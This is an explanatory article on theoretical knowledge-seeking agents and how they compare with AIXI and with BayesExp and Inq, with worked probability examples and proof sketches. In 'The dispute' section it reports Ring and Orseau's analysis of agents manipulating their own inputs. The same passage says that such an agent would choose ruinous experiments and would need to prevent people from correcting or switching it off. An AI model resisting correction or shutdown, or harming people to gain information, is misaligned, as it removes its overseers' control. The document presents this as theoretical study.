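# Knowledge-seeking agents: information gain as the sole objective

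## What is a knowledge-seeking agent, and why was it proposed?

A knowledge-seeking agent is a theoretical artificial agent that receives no reward and acts only to learn as much as possible about its world. Laurent Orseau proposed it in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) as an alternative to agents that learn by pursuing rewards. Ring and Orseau argued in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) that, unlike a reward-seeking agent, it would not cheat by manipulating its own inputs. Nobody can build the agent in its exact form, because it weighs every environment that a computer program could generate and plans with unlimited computing power. Theorists use it to study what an objective would lead an agent to do if computation were unlimited.

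### Actions, observations and beliefs

The agent repeatedly picks an action and receives an observation from its environment. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and observes, from a maze on a screen to the whole physical world. The history, which is the sequence of actions and observations so far, is all the evidence the agent has. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis with working demonstrations of such agents, points out that this scheme keeps the agent separate from its environment. A real machine would be an embedded agent, with its code and memory part of the world it acts on.

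Since the agent doesn't know how its environment works, it keeps a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis gives probabilities of observations for every sequence of actions. It also has a weight, called the prior before an observation and the posterior after it. The agent's overall prediction, called the mixture, is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current weights.

Suppose the environment is a box with a red button, a blue button and a lamp. The agent considers two hypotheses. If the wiring is sound, the red button always lights the lamp; if a wire is loose, the red button lights it half the time. The blue button does nothing in either case. The agent initially gives the two hypotheses equal weight and presses red.

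| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance that red lights the lamp | Posterior if the lamp lights | Posterior if it stays dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound wiring | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Loose wire | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

The mixture puts the chance of light at 3/4. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each hypothesis by multiplying its prior by the probability it assigned to the observation, then dividing by the mixture's probability for that observation. If the lamp lights, the probability of sound wiring becomes (1/2 × 1) ÷ 3/4, or 2/3. A dark lamp would reduce it to zero, and no later observation could raise it again, since zero times anything is zero. Theorists therefore normally give every hypothesis a prior above zero. Aslanides mentions an informal name, "Bayes Hell", for the situation of an agent that has wrongly given the true hypothesis zero probability.

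Information gain is how far an observation moves the agent's posterior from its prior, measured in bits by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It differs from entropy, which is the average uncertainty of a probability distribution, also in bits. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. The mixture's forecast for the red button has an entropy of 0.81 bits, but the expected information gain from pressing red is only 0.31 bits. A dark lamp settles which hypothesis is true and yields 1 bit, while a lit lamp, which the agent thought more likely, yields only 0.08, and the expected gain is the average of the two weighted by their probabilities. Pressing blue yields no information, so a knowledge-seeking agent presses red.

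The half bit between 0.81 and 0.31 is the loose wire's own randomness, and no amount of pressing will remove it. An entropy-seeking agent values that half bit because it seeks observations it cannot predict, while an information-seeking agent doesn't, because it maximizes expected information gain about which hypothesis is true. Both are called knowledge-seeking agents. Orseau's 2011 agent was entropy-seeking. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he said that it works only in deterministic environments, where the same actions always bring the same observations, and that elsewhere it might stare at a detuned television forever. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaced it with the information-seeking agent.

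The agent's behavior also depends on its horizon, which is how far ahead it counts future gains. An agent with a short horizon pursues whatever it can learn at the next step. Ring and Orseau's early knowledge-seeking agent instead aims, at every step, to know as much as possible a fixed number of steps later, regardless of what it knows in between. Such an agent will walk down a long, dull corridor if there is something to find out at the end. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) allow the horizon to grow with the agent's age, and they remark that people, too, generally become less short-sighted as they get older.

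### Between Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Orseau described his agent as standing halfway between two older constructions.

Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, is a universal method for predicting the next symbol in a sequence. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could have produced the sequence. Each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight, so simple explanations start with most of the weight. The method learns quickly because whenever its most probable forecast is wrong, it eliminates programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. Ring and Orseau use this to estimate the number of errors: if the program behind the sequence is 1,000 bits long, the predictor will make roughly 1,000 mistakes in total. However, no computer can carry out the calculation exactly. Solomonoff induction also takes no actions,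 and its predictions don't affect which symbols come next.

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter splits each input into an ordinary part and a numerical reward, and gives the agent the task of maximizing the sum of future rewards. To choose an action, AIXI considers every observation that might follow, weights each by its probability under a mixture of all computable environments, and assumes that it will then take the best action available. It repeats this process up to its horizon and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. On the *AIXIjs* web page, Aslanides calls AIXI the "active" generalization of Solomonoff induction.

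A predictor observes the next symbol whatever it predicted, so a false hypothesis that predicts badly eventually loses weight. An agent observes only the consequences of the actions it takes, so if it avoids an action, it may never get the evidence that would correct a false belief about that action.

The knowledge-seeking agent plans and acts as AIXI does, but it has no reward. As in Solomonoff induction, what matters is which hypotheses survive the evidence. The agent replaces AIXI's reward with a measure of its own knowledge and picks the actions it expects to increase that measure most.

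### Why drop the reward?

Orseau objected that a "teacher" must define AIXI's rewards, and with them its tasks, so AIXI is not a fully autonomous agent. The journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (Orseau, 2014), added that one can therefore regard AIXI as an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. Rewards are also easy to define badly. Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, in the hope that it will explore. It soon discovers that driving in circles brings the most reward.

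This objection has limits. Ring and Orseau define every agent in this family by a utility function (a rule that scores histories), a horizon, a prior, and sets of possible actions and observations. A designer has to supply all of these for a knowledge-seeking agent too, and "learn as much as possible" is a choice of goal like any other. However, the agent doesn't need a person or device to keep rewarding it while it runs.

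Orseau's other objection rests on a proof about asymptotic optimality, the guarantee that an agent's performance approaches the best possible from its current situation. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets a weak version of this guarantee, which lets an agent keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time. Orseau (2010) proved the conjecture false for any fixed prior in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the proof works mainly because AIXI eventually stops exploring.

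As a rough illustration, suppose an agent can play "up", which gives half a point every time, or "down", which has given nothing so far. Each time it tries "down", it gives up half a point. It will keep trying while its mixture gives enough weight to hypotheses in which "down" turns out well later. But each disappointing try reduces that weight, and at some point the expected gain no longer makes up for the lost half point. From then on the agent always plays "up". If "down" starts giving a full point after the last try, the agent will never find out, even though it has applied Bayes' rule correctly and its estimate of the reward from "up" is perfectly accurate. As Aslanides describes the general result, AIXI learns in the long run how good its own policy is, but that policy isn't guaranteed to be the best one. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform arbitrarily badly.

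A cleverer reward-seeker can only partly avoid this. Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that explores in bursts and achieves the weak guarantee in deterministic computable environments, for some ways of discounting future rewards. They also proved that, with any computable discounting, no agent achieves the strong guarantee, which requires performance itself, not just its average, to approach the best possible. Their proof uses the same two actions. An agent that plays optimally in the limit cannot keep choosing "down" for long stretches, so they build a second world that gives a full point for "down" only after a stretch longer than the agent will ever try.

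A knowledge-seeking agent faces no conflict between exploration and exploitation, because trying something uncertain is how it gains information, its only objective. As Orseau put it in the MIRI interview, "exploration is exploitation". Jan Leike likewise writes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that such agents have nothing to balance and can concentrate on exploring. This allowed Orseau to prove strong asymptotic optimality for his agent with a class of horizons. His theorem measures performance by knowledge, so it doesn't contradict Lattimore and Hutter's result, which measures it by reward, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will earn reward.

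How much AIXI's failure counts against it is also debatable. Some environments contain traps, situations that an agent can enter but never leave. Lattimore and Hutter concede that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because nothing it could do there would be any better. Aslanides, citing Leike, goes further and says that in uncertain environments with traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it is reckless enough to eventually fall into them. On that view, it may be sensible for an agent to stop exploring. Orseau's proof shows that AIXI can miss something better forever, but not that it should have looked for it.

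### Curiosity before 2011

The idea of valuing an action by what one learns from it is much older than Orseau's agent. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a way to measure the information in an experiment, for people choosing between experiments. His measure is how much the experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about an unknown quantity. The 0.31 bits for the red button is this expected reduction, calculated before anyone presses it.

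Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea to artificial agents. *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (2016) traces the discussion of information-seeking behaviour in machines back to his 1991 work. His review, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, describes the principle as an internal reward for creating or discovering surprising patterns that allow better prediction or compression of data. The agent is rewarded for improving its predictions or compression, so it gains nothing from a pattern it has already mastered or from noise that contains no pattern.

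Storck and colleagues came closest to the later theory in 1995, with agents that maximize information gain about their environment. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) compares several such built-in motives in one notation and groups the 1995 work with the information-seeking agent of 2013 under knowledge seeking.

By 2011, researchers had already studied curiosity in machines and measured it in bits. Orseau extended the idea to all computable environments, using the same set of hypotheses as Solomonoff induction, and made learning the agent's only goal. Much work on curiosity treats it as a means to another goal. In *Towards Information-Seeking Agents*, for example, agents play guessing games, and the researchers found that rules of thumb based on information gain improved performance. Orseau's agent has no task beyond learning, so it never reaches a point where it has learned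 enough to turn to something else.

### The dispute

Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of agent that could all tamper with their own inputs through a hypothetical device, the delusion box, and concluded that only the knowledge-seeker behaves as designed. It has a reason to leave the device alone because it would learn nothing from observations it wrote itself. They suggested that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited for an artificial general intelligence. However, its objective counts only expected information and ignores what matters to people, so the agent would choose a ruinous experiment over a harmless one if it expected to learn more from it. Ring and Orseau also note that the agent must prevent its environment from modifying it if it is to keep choosing its actions intelligently, and that environment includes any people who might want to correct it or switch it off.

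## How does the agent measure knowledge and choose its actions?

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter point out that replacing an AIXI-style agent's utility function is enough to make it knowledge-seeking. The new function determines what counts as learning, and theorists have tried three versions of it.

All three use the agent's hypotheses and their weights, and a little notation keeps the formulas short. Let h be a hypothesis, w(h) its current weight, and h(o) the probability it gives to observation o after the action that the agent is considering. Σₕ means a sum over all hypotheses, and Σₒ a sum over all possible observations. The mixture's probability for o is then

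m(o) = Σₕ w(h) × h(o)

and Bayes' rule gives the posterior weight of a hypothesis as

w(h | o) = w(h) × h(o) ÷ m(o)

### Three ways to score an observation

Ring and Orseau's early agent considers only deterministic programs. Such a program either reproduces the whole history or fails to, so the agent learns by discarding the programs that fail. If ρ(history) is the total prior weight of the programs that still fit, the agent's utility is

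u(history) = −ρ(history)

and it rises whenever the agent discards a program. Under Solomonoff's prior the short programs weigh most, so the agent looks for observations that rule out simple explanations. Ring and Orseau describe this as maximizing the Kolmogorov complexity of what the agent knows about its environment. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

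Suppose eight programs of equal weight still fit the history, and their combined weight is 1. If four predict one result of an experiment and four predict another, half the weight will remain whichever result occurs. If seven predict one result and one predicts the other, the agent has a 7/8 chance of keeping 7/8 of the weight and a 1/8 chance of keeping 1/8, so it expects to keep about 0.78. If all eight agree, it keeps all the weight. The agent chooses the experiment with the even split because it expects that one to leave the least weight.

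In general, an observation with probability p leaves a fraction p of the weight, so the fraction the agent expects to keep is the sum of the squared probabilities, Σₒ m(o)². Aslanides therefore calls this agent Square-KSA, where KSA stands for knowledge-seeking agent.

The entropy-seeking agent, or Shannon-KSA, uses a logarithm instead. It gives each observation a score of −log₂ m(o), so an observation with a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits. The expected score is the Shannon entropy of the mixture's prediction:

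H(m) = −Σₒ m(o) log₂ m(o)

The agent that uses squares and the entropy-seeking agent both prefer actions whose results they cannot predict, but they don't always rank actions in the same order. For example, suppose one experiment has two equally likely results and another has a 70% result and three 10% results. The agent that uses squares prefers the first, because it expects to keep 0.50 of the weight instead of 0.52. The entropy-seeking agent prefers the second, which has an entropy of 1.36 bits instead of 1. Aslanides traces the difference to rare events. For observations with a probability above one half, the two scores are roughly the same apart from a constant. But as the probability approaches zero, the logarithmic score grows without limit, while the other score never rises above zero.

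The information-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues, also known as KL-KSA, scores each observation by its information gain. Written out, this Kullback-Leibler divergence is

gain(o) = Σₕ w(h | o) log₂ [w(h | o) ÷ w(h)]

Aslanides defines information gain slightly differently, as the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior, and so does Leike in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. The agent cannot change its current uncertainty, so under this definition it looks for the action that it expects will leave it least uncertain.

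The two definitions can give very different scores for the same observation. Suppose a sealed jar holds either salt or sugar, and the agent is 90% sure it's salt. A test strip identifies the contents correctly 90% of the time, whichever they are. If the strip indicates sugar, Bayes' rule moves the agent to 50% for each. Its uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so the entropy definition gives a score of −0.53, even though the strip provided good evidence. The divergence is never negative, and here it is 0.74. If the strip indicates salt, the entropy definition gives 0.37 and the divergence 0.10.

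But the agent has to choose before it sees the result, so only the expected score affects its choice. It expects the strip to indicate salt 82% of the time and sugar 18%, which gives an expected gain of 0.21 bits under both definitions. The two expected gains are always equal, so either definition produces the same choices.

Aslanides describes knowledge as an objective quantity once the hypotheses and prior are chosen, but that choice can greatly change how much an agent expects to learn. An agent that starts out 50% sure of salt expects to gain 0.53 bits from the same strip, two and a half times as much as the agent that was already 90% sure.

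### From scores to actions

To turn any of these scores into a decision, Ring and Orseau use two equations that refer to each other:

value(action) = Σₒ m(o) × value(history extended by that action and o)

value(history) = weight × u(history) + value(best next action)

The agent then takes the action with the highest value. The horizon function sets the weight given to the score at each future step. This weight is zero beyond the horizon, so the agent can start its calculation there and work backward. Its plan can depend on what it observes, so it can plan to do one thing if the strip turns blue and another if it doesn't.

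Suppose the agent gives salt and sugar equal weight. It can use the strip now, or spend one step walking to a laboratory whose test is always right. With a horizon of one step, the agent uses the strip, because it expects to gain 0.53 bits of information about the jar from the strip and none from the walk.

With a horizon of two steps, the agent could use one strip and then another with independent errors. The first strip would bring 0.53 bits and leave the agent 90% sure of one answer, so the second would bring only 0.21 more, for a total of 0.74. Walking and then using the laboratory would bring 0 bits and then 1, so the agent walks.

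Many versions of the agent also discount future scores, multiplying each by a factor that gets smaller the further in the future the score is. If a score one step away counts for half, the laboratory plan is worth 0.5 bits and the two strips are worth 0.64, so the agent now starts with a strip. It chooses the laboratory plan only if the discount factor is above about 0.67.

The information gains of successive steps add up, on average, to the gain from the whole sequence, as the 0.53 and 0.21 bits did. The entropies of successive predictions also add up, because the probability of a sequence is a product and the logarithm turns a product into a sum. Without discounting, an agent that maximizes the sum over steps therefore also maximizes the total at the horizon. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) accordingly defines both values for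 the whole sequence of observations up to a final step.

Squared probabilities don't add up in this way. An agent that summed −ρ(history) over every step would gain by discarding programs early, even if it knew less in the end. Ring and Orseau avoid this by giving a weight of 1 to the step a fixed distance ahead and 0 to all others.

Under their solution, the agent may have no reason to hurry, because the step that counts moves forward as the agent does. Suppose that one test would resolve all of the agent's uncertainty, and the agent could run it now or at the next step. Both plans leave it equally well informed at the step that counts. Ring and Orseau break ties by a fixed ordering of the actions, so if "wait" comes before "test", the agent will wait, face the same tie again and never run the test. Discounting a sum of gains removes the tie, because a gain now is worth more than the same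 gain later.

If the horizon is unlimited, the totals may be infinite, and the agent then can't compare its plans. Leike uses a finite horizon in his thesis, which guarantees that a best plan exists. He adds that discounting also keeps the totals finite, and that for information gain, a prior with finite entropy does too.

### Uncertainty and noise

A short derivation shows exactly how entropy and information gain differ. Before it acts, the agent's expected gain is the average of gain(o) over all observations:

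Σₒ m(o) Σₕ w(h | o) log₂ [w(h | o) ÷ w(h)]

Bayes' rule allows two substitutions. It makes m(o) × w(h | o) equal to w(h) × h(o), and it makes w(h | o) ÷ w(h) equal to h(o) ÷ m(o). The expected gain is therefore

Σₕ w(h) Σₒ h(o) log₂ [h(o) ÷ m(o)]

The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of one hypothesis's prediction from the mixture's prediction. The outer sum averages this divergence over the hypotheses according to their weights. So the agent expects to learn most where hypotheses with substantial weight make very different predictions. If all the hypotheses make the same prediction, the mixture makes it too, and the expected gain is zero.

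The logarithm of a quotient is a difference, so this expression splits into two parts. The part with log₂ h(o) is the average entropy of the hypotheses' own predictions, with a minus sign. In the part with log₂ m(o), adding up w(h) × h(o) over the hypotheses gives m(o) again, which leaves the entropy of the mixture's prediction. Together they give

expected information gain = H(m) − Σₕ w(h) H(h)

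The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will observe. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. In the earlier lamp example, the two terms were 0.81 and 0.5 bits.

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* expresses the same quantity as the mutual information between the environment's parameters and the agent's future sensor values, given its actions. Mutual information is symmetric, which means that, on average, an observation reduces uncertainty about the hypothesis as much as knowing the hypothesis would reduce uncertainty about the observation. One can therefore calculate the expected gain either from the agent's beliefs before and after the observation or from its predictions alone.

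The same paper counts what the agent learns about these parameters but not about the prior behind them, while noting that one could in principle include both. A designer therefore has to decide which unknowns count, and the agent will not try to learn about the rest.

In a deterministic world, each hypothesis predicts a single outcome for each action, so its prediction has no entropy and the second term is zero. Expected information gain then equals the entropy of the mixture's prediction, so the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents assign the same value to any given action. An agent that uses squared probabilities also seeks observations that rule out hypotheses, but it may rank two informative experiments differently from the other two agents.

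The second term matters when the world is random. Aslanides explains the problem using the two quantities that make up the mixture's probability. If a hypothesis's weight w(h) is strictly between 0 and 1, the agent is uncertain whether that hypothesis is true. If h(o), the probability that the hypothesis assigns to an observation, is strictly between 0 and 1, the environment is noisy according to that hypothesis. Either can produce a forecast of 50%, so an agent that sees only the forecast cannot tell whether it comes from the agent's own uncertainty or from noise in the environment.

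The jar example, with equal weights for salt and sugar, can be extended with two distractions. One is a fair coin, and the other is a display that shows one of four symbols at random, regardless of what the jar contains.

| Action | Sum of squared probabilities | Entropy of the mixture's prediction (bits) | Average entropy of the hypotheses' predictions (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
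|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the laboratory test | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Use the test strip | 0.50 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Flip the coin | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Watch the display | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The mixture gives the strip a 50% chance of indicating salt, so its result has 1 bit of entropy. Under either hypothesis alone, one result has a 90% probability, so 0.47 bits of that entropy are noise and the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. The display's four symbols are equally likely under both hypotheses, so its 2 bits of entropy are all noise and the expected gain is zero.

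Given a choice between the strip and the display, the entropy-seeking agent watches the display and the information-seeking agent uses the strip. The agent that uses squared probabilities also watches the display, since the display's 0.25 is lower than the strip's 0.50. Without the display, the entropy-seeking agent has no preference among a perfect test, a fairly good one and a coin unrelated to the jar.

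Repetition makes this worse, because every look at the display yields another 2 bits of entropy, whereas one bit of information settles what is in the jar. Aslanides notes that one can always build a noise source with enough entropy to outweigh everything else an entropy-seeking agent could explore. A display with 1,024 equally likely symbols, for instance, would yield 10 bits per look. In his simulations, entropy-seeking agents got stuck on a noise source.

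The information-seeking agent will look at something that seems irregular as long as it gives some weight to a possible pattern and another look could test it. Suppose it gives 10% weight to the display always showing a star and 90% to the symbols being random. Its first look then has an expected gain of 0.18 bits. If the display shows anything but a star, the agent drops the idea of a constant star and has nothing more to learn there. If a star appears, the weight of that idea rises to 31%, and another look is worthwhile.

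For this to work, the agent must have a hypothesis that treats the display as random. An information-seeking agent that considers only deterministic programs, including one for every possible sequence of symbols, would keep learning by its own measure, because each symbol rules out the programs that predicted a different one. If the programs' weight is split evenly among the four symbols each time, the agent gains 2 bits per look for as long as it watches, just like the entropy-seeker. Orseau and colleagues designed their agent for countable sets of stochastic hypotheses and show that it does not treat noise as information.

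### When probabilities don't add up to one

An entropy-seeking agent can also go wrong without noisy observations. When the hypotheses are computer programs, as in Solomonoff's prior, a program may stop or run forever without producing the next symbol. The mixture's probabilities for the next observation then add up to less than 1, because the remainder is the probability that no observation comes.

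In a small example from Leike and Hutter, an agent looks one step ahead and chooses between actions α and β. It gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under both, α has a 10% chance of producing an observation and a 90% chance of ending the environment. The observation would be 0 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other, so seeing it would tell the agent which is true. Under both hypotheses, β has a 50% chance of producing the observation 0 and a 50% chance of ending the environment, so it teaches the agent nothing.

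With unnormalized probabilities, the mixture gives each of the two possible observations after α a probability of 0.05. The entropy formula covers only actual observations, so it yields 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 20, or about 0.432. The one possible observation after β has a probability of 0.5, which gives 0.5 × log₂ 2, or 0.5. The agent therefore chooses β. Leike and Hutter explain that it has treated the probability assigned to histories that end as if it were knowledge.

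Their remedy, which goes back to Solomonoff, is to normalize the mixture. At every step they divide the probability of each possible observation by their total probability. After α, the two observations now have a probability of 1/2 each, and the entropy is 1 bit. After β, the observation 0 is certain and the entropy is zero, so the agent chooses α.

Normalization never lowers the probability of any sequence of observations, and Leike and Hutter infer from this that the normalized mixture predicts just as well as the original. The normalized mixture also remains limit computable, meaning a program can calculate approximations that converge to it, although nobody can tell when they are good enough.

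However, normalization makes the agent ignore the chance that the environment ends. In the example, α produces an observation only one time in ten, yet the normalized agent values it at a full bit, the same as an action that separated the two hypotheses just as well and never ended the environment. Expected information gain doesn't need normalization here, because it is 0.1 bits for α and zero for β when calculated from the unnormalized probabilities. The information-seeking agent would therefore choose α anyway, and the 90% chance of learning nothing would still count against it.

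## What is it guaranteed to learn?

AIXI and the information-seeking agent are both guaranteed to learn to predict the results of the actions they take. The information-seeking agent is also guaranteed to learn to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, even when both agents start from the same hypotheses and update them by the same rule.

### Actions taken and actions not taken

A policy is a rule that chooses an action after every history. Leike proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that, whatever policy an agent follows, the reward its mixture predicts for that policy converges to the policy's true expected reward. This is because the mixture includes the true environment's predictions, multiplied by their prior weight. If that weight is 1/1,000, the mixture can never underestimate the probability of a whole history by more than a factor of 1,000. If the mixture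 kept giving each next observation half its true probability, it would exceed that factor after ten observations, so such errors must die away.

But the agent's prediction errors die away only along the histories that its policy produces. Leike's "dogmatic prior" shows that an agent can stay badly wrong about everything else. The prior is built around any computable policy, such as always pressing the blue button. It gives every hypothesis a twin that makes the same predictions as long as the agent follows the policy, but predicts zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The twins get 99% of the weight. While the agent presses blue, each hypothesis and its twin predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights. AIXI will keep pressing blue as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from doing so. It learns to predict the results of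 pressing blue very accurately, but never finds out whether pressing another button, such as a red one, would have been harmless.

This prior doesn't hold back an information-seeking agent in the same way. Suppose that pressing red lights a lamp under every original hypothesis and leaves it dark under every twin. Pressing red then has an expected gain of at least 0.08 bits, and that figure doesn't shrink while the agent presses blue. Once the expected gain from pressing blue falls below that, the agent presses red.

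### Why the information-seeking agent learns both

Orseau and colleagues proved the general result as Theorem 7 of their 2013 paper. The argument is easiest to follow for a prior with finite entropy.

The expected gains of successive steps add up, and their total cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. An agent that thinks the jar is equally likely to hold salt or sugar can expect to gain at most 1 bit about it, however many tests it runs. So the expected gains along the agent's path must shrink toward zero.

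This is also true of AIXI's path. But AIXI doesn't choose its path by information gain, so a large gain can remain available elsewhere forever, like the 0.08 bits behind the red button. The information-seeking agent follows the plan with the highest expected gain. When that plan's expected gain is close to zero, so is every other plan's, including those the agent will never carry out.

It remains to show that a small expected gain means accurate predictions. The expected gain is a weighted average of the hypotheses' divergences from the mixture, and none of its terms is negative. The true hypothesis's term therefore cannot be larger than the whole:

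weight of the true hypothesis × divergence of its prediction from the mixture's ≤ expected gain

Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.1 and the best plan has an expected gain of 0.001 bits. Then, for every plan, the true prediction diverges from the mixture's by at most 0.01 bits, so the agent's probability for any event is off by at most about six percentage points.

The bound would be useless if the weight of the true hypothesis could converge to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, prove that this has probability zero. They consider 1 divided by the weight, and show that its expected value after the next observation equals its present value. For example, if the wire of the lamp in the first section is loose, that hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/2, so the quantity is 2. When the agent presses red, the lamp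 lights half the time, which reduces the weight to 1/3 and raises the quantity to 3. The other half of the time the lamp stays dark, which raises the weight to 1 and reduces the quantity to 1. The average of 3 and 1 is 2, the starting value. A non-negative quantity with this property converges to a finite value with probability 1, so the weight does not converge to zero.

The theorem has three limits that are easy to miss. First, it covers only predictions, so if two hypotheses predict the same results for every action, the agent may never find out which one is true. Second, it covers only what the agent could do from its current situation. If the agent goes through one of two doors and both lock behind it, it may never learn what was behind the other. Third, it gives no bound on how long learning takes, and Leike thinks concrete rates of convergence are probably impossible for such a large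 set of environments.

### What "optimal" means when the goal is knowledge

Leike and Hutter report that the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents are both strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Here, value is the agent's own measure of knowledge, and it is compared with the best that any policy could achieve in the true environment from the same point.

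That is a demanding standard, because the best policy may depend on facts the agent doesn't have. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to eight programs. It prefers an experiment that splits them four to four, which gains 1 bit, to one that splits them seven to one. But if the true program is the one that the second experiment separates from the other seven, that experiment would gain 3 bits, and someone who knew the true program would choose it. Asymptotic optimality allows such shortfalls early on but requires them to vanish over time.

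Orseau's proof covers only a class of horizon functions, and the result cannot hold for every horizon. For example, an agent that counts only what it will learn at a single step, always a fixed distance ahead, may put off a decisive test forever, so its value stays below the best possible.

When the prior has finite entropy and the agent collects the information, the best available gain approaches zero, so the agent's shortfall must too. Optimality in this sense is therefore a weak guarantee. The theorem about actions not taken is more informative because it describes how well the agent can predict its environment.

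### BayesExp

A reward-seeking agent, too, needs accurate predictions about every action to find the best policy. It might therefore explore like an information-seeking agent for a while and then switch to maximizing reward. But Leike points out that the right time to switch depends on the true environment, which the agent doesn't know.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in his 2013 thesis, avoids a single switch. The agent has a threshold that starts above zero and shrinks toward it over time. It also uses an effective horizon, the number of steps that covers all but a small fraction of the total discount weight. That fraction equals the current threshold. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.01, for example, the effective horizon is 459 steps. The agent then repeats the following procedure:

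1. Calculate the highest information gain it can expect within the effective horizon.
2. If this exceeds the threshold, follow the most informative policy for the whole effective horizon.
3. Otherwise, take one step of the policy with the highest expected reward, and check again.

The agent commits to exploring for the whole horizon because shorter excursions may reveal nothing. In Leike's example, a path to a high reward opens at an unknown time, and the agent must follow it to the end to find out whether it has opened. The threshold has to shrink because the agent could ignore small errors forever if it were fixed.

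The threshold must not shrink too fast. Suppose the prior has an entropy of 20 bits. While the threshold is at least 0.01 bits, each exploration phase has an expected gain of more than 0.01 bits, so the expected number of phases is at most 2,000. Each phase lasts at most 459 steps, so together they take an expected 918,000 steps at most, less than 1% of a life of 100 million steps. In general, the effective horizon divided by the threshold has to grow more slowly than the agent's age.

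Under that condition, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. As Leike and Hutter summarize the proof, the agent exploits only when little is left to learn, so its value at those steps approaches the best possible. Because the share of time it spends exploring also shrinks to zero, its average shortfall in value goes to zero.

The condition also limits how farsighted the agent can become. If its effective horizon were always a tenth of its age, every exploration phase would take up a substantial part of its life, and the average would not converge. Geometric discounting, which multiplies the weight on future steps by the same factor each time, satisfies the condition, but power discounting doesn't, because its horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age.

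### Inq

BayesExp can still do badly infinitely often, because it may give up most of the reward within its horizon whenever it begins a long exploration phase. The strong guarantee rules this out. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy, meaning one that always chooses the same action after the same history, can achieve that guarantee. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* stresses that their proof does not cover stochastic policies.

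A random policy can let its probability of exploring fall to zero and still explore infinitely often. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will do so about 14 times on average in its first million steps. By then its chance of exploring at each step is about one in a million, but the expected number of explorations still grows without limit.

Cohen and colleagues used this freedom to build the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. It considers "expeditions", which are plans for gathering as much information as possible in a given number of steps. At each step it may take the first action of an expedition or continue one that began earlier. For an expedition of m steps, the probability of taking the relevant action is

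the smaller of 1 ÷ (m² × (m + 1)) and η × expected information gain

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. The gain is the one expected at the start of the expedition. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the action with the highest expected reward.

The first quantity in the formula is a cap that keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It is 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/36 for each step of a three-step one. Inq never commits to finishing an expedition, so to complete one it must choose the same expedition again at every step. Even at the cap, the chance of choosing all three steps of a three-step expedition is only 1 in 46,656. This inefficiency is deliberate, because an agent committed to finishing long expeditions would suffer the same repeated collapses in value as BayesExp.

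The proof again uses the fact that the expected total information gain cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. As long as a three-step expedition offers a substantial gain, Inq has some chance of completing it. If this went on forever, the expected total would exceed that limit, so the gain on offer must fall to zero, and the probability of exploring falls with it. By the argument above, Inq's predictions then become accurate for every plan, and it almost always takes the action that is best according to those predictions.

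Inq thus has the strong guarantee: its value approaches the best possible with probability 1 in every computable environment. But the budget argument allows very slow progress. Suppose η is 1, the prior has an entropy of 20 bits, and three-step expeditions have an expected gain of 0.01 bits. Inq then chooses each of their steps with probability 0.01, so its chance of choosing all three is one in a million. The argument therefore guarantees an expected gain of only a hundred-millionth of a bit from each starting point, which would allow this situation to last for about six billion steps. Inq may learn much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

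The guarantee also requires a bounded horizon, meaning that the agent doesn't become ever more farsighted. Inq's predictions become accurate for any fixed number of steps ahead, but if the number of steps that matter kept growing, it might grow faster than the agent could learn about them. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would then fail, and more tentatively that every agent would.

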